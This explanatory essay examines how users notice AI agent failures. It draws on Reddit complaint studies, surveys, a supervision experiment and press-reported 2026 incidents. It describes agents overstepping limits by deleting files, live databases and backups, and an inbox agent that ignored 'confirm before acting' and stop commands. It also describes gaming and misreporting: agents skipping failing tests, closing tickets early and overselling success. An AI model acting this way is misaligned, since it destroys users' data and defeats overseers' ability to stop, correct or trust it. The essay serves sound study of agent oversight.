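An agent may treat recovery as impossible when it isn't. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that a Replit coding agent wrongly told a user that recovery was impossible. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before it answers.

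## Reports from deployed agents: what users notice and what incidents show

Reports from deployed agents show fairly well what users notice and how they respond, but not how often agents go wrong, because an error usually becomes known only when the user notices it and tells somebody. In an experiment, researchers can also count the errors a user would have missed, because they know what the agent should have done.

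### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and language models. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 4,367 (2.7%), describing 6,623 failures. They excluded complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable of a task.

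The model's search found only 66% of the failures in 95 posts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, though about 95% of its labels were correct. The model had already flagged most of those posts, so it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the full collection.

None of the 23 categories of failure is for literal misreadings. The two largest kinds of adherence failure are closer to the opposite, with the agent ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0% of failures) or departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved (11.5%). The nearest match is what Mittal and colleagues call deceptive optimization, in which the agent appears to succeed without achieving what the user wanted, for example by exploiting the way the task was specified. It accounts for 127 failures, or 1.9%. That count may include cases where the agent cheated knowingly, and it excludes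 misreadings the user never noticed.

Adherence failures fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7% over the 18 months. This is a share of complaints, so it can fall even if agents ignore instructions as often as before. For example, if users reported 314 adherence failures at both the start and the end, but reports of all other failures rose from 686 to about 1,200, the adherence share would drop from 31.4% to 20.7%. A change like this may partly explain the drop, because complaints about agents that kept running without progress or wasted resources made up a growing share.

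Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by delegating larger tasks. That seems plausible, but it wouldn't mean fewer literal misreadings. An agent that follows the wording of its instructions more closely will violate that wording less often, but it could still miss what the user meant while following the wording just as often as before.

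### Why posts and memory don't measure frequency

People tend to post about failures that are unusual, damaging or infuriating. Asking users to recall failures can also miss some kinds. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

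Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Each category had at least one participant who said it had. These answers were almost unrelated to both the unprompted memories and the Reddit posts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.06 for the memories and 0.03 for the Reddit posts.

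| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

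Thirteen of the 16 people asked about flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure, probably because it is too ordinary to come to mind.

The prompted answers are the best of the three measures, but they still count only failures that people noticed. Thirteen of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimization had not experienced it, as far as they knew. Some of them may have accepted a result that met the wording of their request without checking further. The answers also show only whether a person had ever experienced a failure, not how often.

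### Serious failures and noticeable ones

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated acting on something consequential without asking, bypassing a security control and misreporting completed work as both highly serious and hard to notice.

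This is evidence against the claim that errors are visible, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, who were judging written scenarios that made the failure easy to see. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Failures that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as more serious and harder to notice, which could produce some of the correlation by itself. People may also have judged a failure to be serious because they expected it to stay hidden.

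The participants' remedies suggest what it takes to notice a problem. Changing the instructions was the most common, at 36% of the longer-term measures they described. For agents that misreported their work or passed a check without doing the job, people more often proposed inspecting the results by hand. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant began routinely reading its changes before accepting them instead of trusting its summary. That habit would also help with literal misreadings, because an agent that takes an instruction too literally can still summarize its work accurately.

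### Supervising an agent for a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observed what people did rather than relying, as surveys do, on what they say they would notice. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had assigned.

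One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The 35 participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. Rules that settle questions in advance should suit unattended work better. This group faced 245 overreaching actions, and 148 (60%) went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

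The other two groups did somewhat better. Yan's figures imply that about 40% of the overreaching actions got through when people approved every action, and about 46% when a model reviewed them. The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

People often approved actions that the task didn't call for, even when they were shown the action. These approvals weren't necessarily oversights, since a participant might have been happy for the agent to do a little extra, and nobody was risking their own money or files. Asking for approval should be even less likely to stop a literal misreading. If the agent with the customer accounts asked permission to close one, the action would be exactly what the manager had requested, and only someone who knew that this customer had ordered in December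 would have a reason to refuse.

### When people correct real agents

In the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, developers corrected the agent after it had finished a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted it. One reason is that they had little time to interrupt, since the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds and 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half.

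Developers pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all the code, some of it or none, so those who handed over all the writing evidently still read the results. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues observe that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users usually find errors only when they inspect the output. They also cite a separate analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions. A search for false claims of success could miss a literal misreading, because an agent can misread an instruction without overselling its work.

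Anthropic has studied how its own users supervise Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, and reports that interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

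The two trends are compatible if experienced users stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. But the first trend may partly reflect the default settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, and some people may have switched this off once they knew the product.

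Somebody has to be present to watch an agent for trouble. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, and the figure is 55 minutes in more recent data from Baumann and colleagues. Even these turns are short compared with an overnight run, so nearly everything known about how people supervise real agents comes from sessions in which the user was close by.

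### Lecture notes deleted over lunch

In some of the incidents the press reported in 2026, the user was not nearby. On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

According to PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Baude learned of this when he came back to a message in which Claude admitted that it had deleted the files by accident and said that nobody could restore them. Claude also mentioned that the page check had found one incorrect citation. But Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

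A request to renumber pages can't be read as a request to delete a syllabus, so this was not a literal misreading. The actual cause is less clear because neither the model nor the way it reached the files is public, as Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. It could have been a misunderstood instruction, a fault in the software that handled the files, or access that was too broad. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude blamed its own carelessness, but a model's account of why it made a mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

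The error was not local either, since it destroyed files unrelated to the old notes. Baude discovered it within a lunch break thanks to the agent's message, and he could reverse it thanks to Dropbox.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September, a developer building software to analyse historical stock options data reported a much larger loss. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without changing the originals. Cross quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

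The fullest account is InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026). The agent had eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went smoothly. For the last one, it had to rebuild a test environment called the mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the disk, in this case the developer's live files.

When the agent cleaned up the old mirror, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, traces this to a script the agent had written, which did not recognise these links. The script deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted and the other 48,218 were live.

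The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the files were already gone. The clean-up had taken 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, which leaves even someone watching no realistic chance to step in. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the files because the agent had deleted their stored contents and history.

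This was a path error. The agent understood that it should delete only the test copy but was wrong about where the copy ended. The instruction was clear, and following it would have protected the files.

The case still counts against one part of the argument for literal agents, which is that a trial on a copy is supposed to expose mistakes without doing damage. The developer did insist on a copy, and ten tasks went well, but the eleventh failed because the copy was still connected to the original. The story comes from a single Reddit post, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes as since deleted, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

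### Two home directories, a company database and an inbox

Two incidents in August look similar. In one, Claude Opus 5 made another path error during a routine backup. It mistook the user's home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it, then replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

In the other, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while Claude was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, which happens when a program uses one name for two different things and picks up the wrong value. The safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may have contributed. Both agents seem to have known what the user wanted and to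 have aimed a command at the wrong place, so understanding the user's purpose better would not obviously have prevented either accident.

The database incident in April involved a company called PocketOS. Cross reports that an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Claude, was troubleshooting a staging environment, a test version of a live system. It found an infrastructure token, a credential that gives access to the company's servers, and deleted the live data and the backups.

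Overreach is the best description, because nobody had asked the agent to delete live data. It may also have made an execution error by mistaking which system the token controlled. Losing the backups removed the most obvious way to repair the damage.

The inbox case, from February, is different because the owner noticed while it was happening. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". As Yan recounts it, the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The agent had either lost the instruction or disregarded it. One possible explanation is that models can follow a prohibition less reliably as a conversation gets longer.

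The person harmed by this error saw it happen and understood it at once, but telling the agent to stop did not work. People who argue for literal agents tend to assume that a person who sees the mistake can stop it. A control that works without the agent's cooperation, such as cutting off its access to the mailbox, would make that assumption safer.

### Two cases that come closer

None of these six cases is a literal misreading. The closest real examples seem to be two of the short, paraphrased accounts that Mittal and colleagues took from Reddit.

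In one case, the user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent added a marker that made the testing program skip them. The program then reported no failures. Even this only loosely fits the wording of the request, because a skipped test has not passed. It would have fit exactly if the user had asked the agent to get rid of the test failures.

In the other, a company judged its customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This largely fits the wording of the target, and it resembles, on a small scale, Wiener's bottle factory, in which a machine keeps pursuing a stated goal after that goal has stopped serving the machine's owner.

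The ticket case shows most clearly why such an error can be hard to see. The company was watching resolution times, which looked better as the problem grew. Customers had evidence of the problem, but only some would write in again and others would give up.

Staff could easily reopen the tickets, but they would first have to find out which ones the agent had closed too early. Meanwhile, customers would have been waiting for help that nobody was planning to give. In the testing case, a developer can remove the marker in seconds, and nothing is lost unless somebody has already released software that would have failed the skipped tests.

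Mittal and colleagues class both cases as deceptive optimization, which may be right. But an agent might skip the tests because it misread the request and thinks the user wants this, or it might know better and be gaming the check. Both would leave the same change in the code, and a few paraphrased sentences aren't enough to tell which happened.

| Case | What the user asked for | What the agent did | Did this fit the words? | Most likely kind of error |
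|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes (November) | Renumber pages in old notes | Deleted a syllabus and a year of notes | No | Unclear, probably execution |
| Options software (September) | Change only the copies | Followed links and deleted the originals | No | Path error |
| Home directory (August) | Make a backup | Took the home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it | No | Path error |
| 700 GB directory (August) | Test safeguards against deletion | Deleted the real directory | No | Execution error |
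| PocketOS (April) | Fix a problem in a test system | Deleted live data and backups | No | Overreach, perhaps with an execution error |
| Inbox (February) | Confirm before acting | Deleted mail without confirming | No | Lost or disregarded instruction |
| Failing tests (undated) | Make the tests pass | Told the program to skip them | Nearly | Literal misreading or gaming |
| Support tickets (undated) | Resolve tickets quickly | Marked them resolved too early | Yes | Literal misreading or gaming |

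These classifications are judgements based on press reports and short user accounts, and a full record of a run could change any of them. In most of the first six rows, though, the agent's action conflicts so plainly with the request that a literal misreading seems very unlikely. The agents would have spared the options software and the inbox if they had read their instructions more strictly and been able to follow them.

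The famous deletions of 2026 are therefore better treated as evidence of how fast an agent can do damage and how much depends on a backup it cannot reach. It would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that literal agents are dangerous.

### Why deletions dominate the reports

Literal misreadings could be rare in practice, or they could be common and seldom reported. A failure reaches the press only if someone notices it and then decides to tell others:

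reports = failures × share noticed × share of noticed failures that people report.

Suppose agents cause 100 large deletions and 1,000 results that are quietly wrong. Users notice 95% of the deletions and publicly report a tenth of those, which gives 9.5 reports. They notice 10% of the wrong results and publicly report one in a hundred of those, which gives one report. Deletions would then make up about 90% of the reports but about 9% of the failures. These numbers are invented, but deletions will be overrepresented whenever people notice and report them far more readily than wrong results.

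Deletions are also easier to notice because the agent often reports them. The agents in the lecture notes case and the options software case told the user what they had done, and the one that wiped a home directory apologised. They could do so because the result conflicted with the request. When an agent has closed 9,800 accounts as instructed, there is no such conflict, so it reports success to the user.

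Some quiet errors turn up when someone looks for them. Baumann and colleagues used a security scanner to check code that developers had accepted. It found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when an agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The developers presumably either missed the weaknesses or didn't mind them. However, security scanners raise false alarms, and agents may have written different kinds of code than people did.

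Few of these weaknesses are likely to be literal misreadings, strictly speaking. But someone who asks for a page where customers can log in rarely adds that it should withstand an attack, so an agent can follow the request as written and still build an insecure page. Because the page works, the developer sees no problem to report.

The reports also cover products unevenly. Claude was the model in five of the six incidents, and Reddit's Claude community supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 failure posts. These counts are weak evidence of whether Claude fails more often than its competitors. Claude was already popular with the people who write such posts, and about 69% of the data from Baumann and colleagues comes from Claude Code.

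To learn how common literal misreadings are, researchers can't rely on complaints. They would have to sample finished runs at random, including ones that satisfied everyone, and ask the person who gave each instruction to compare the result with what they had meant. Liu and colleagues took a step in this direction by examining a random sample of 100 coding sessions, but annotators judged those sessions from the record, which contains only the wishes the developer stated.
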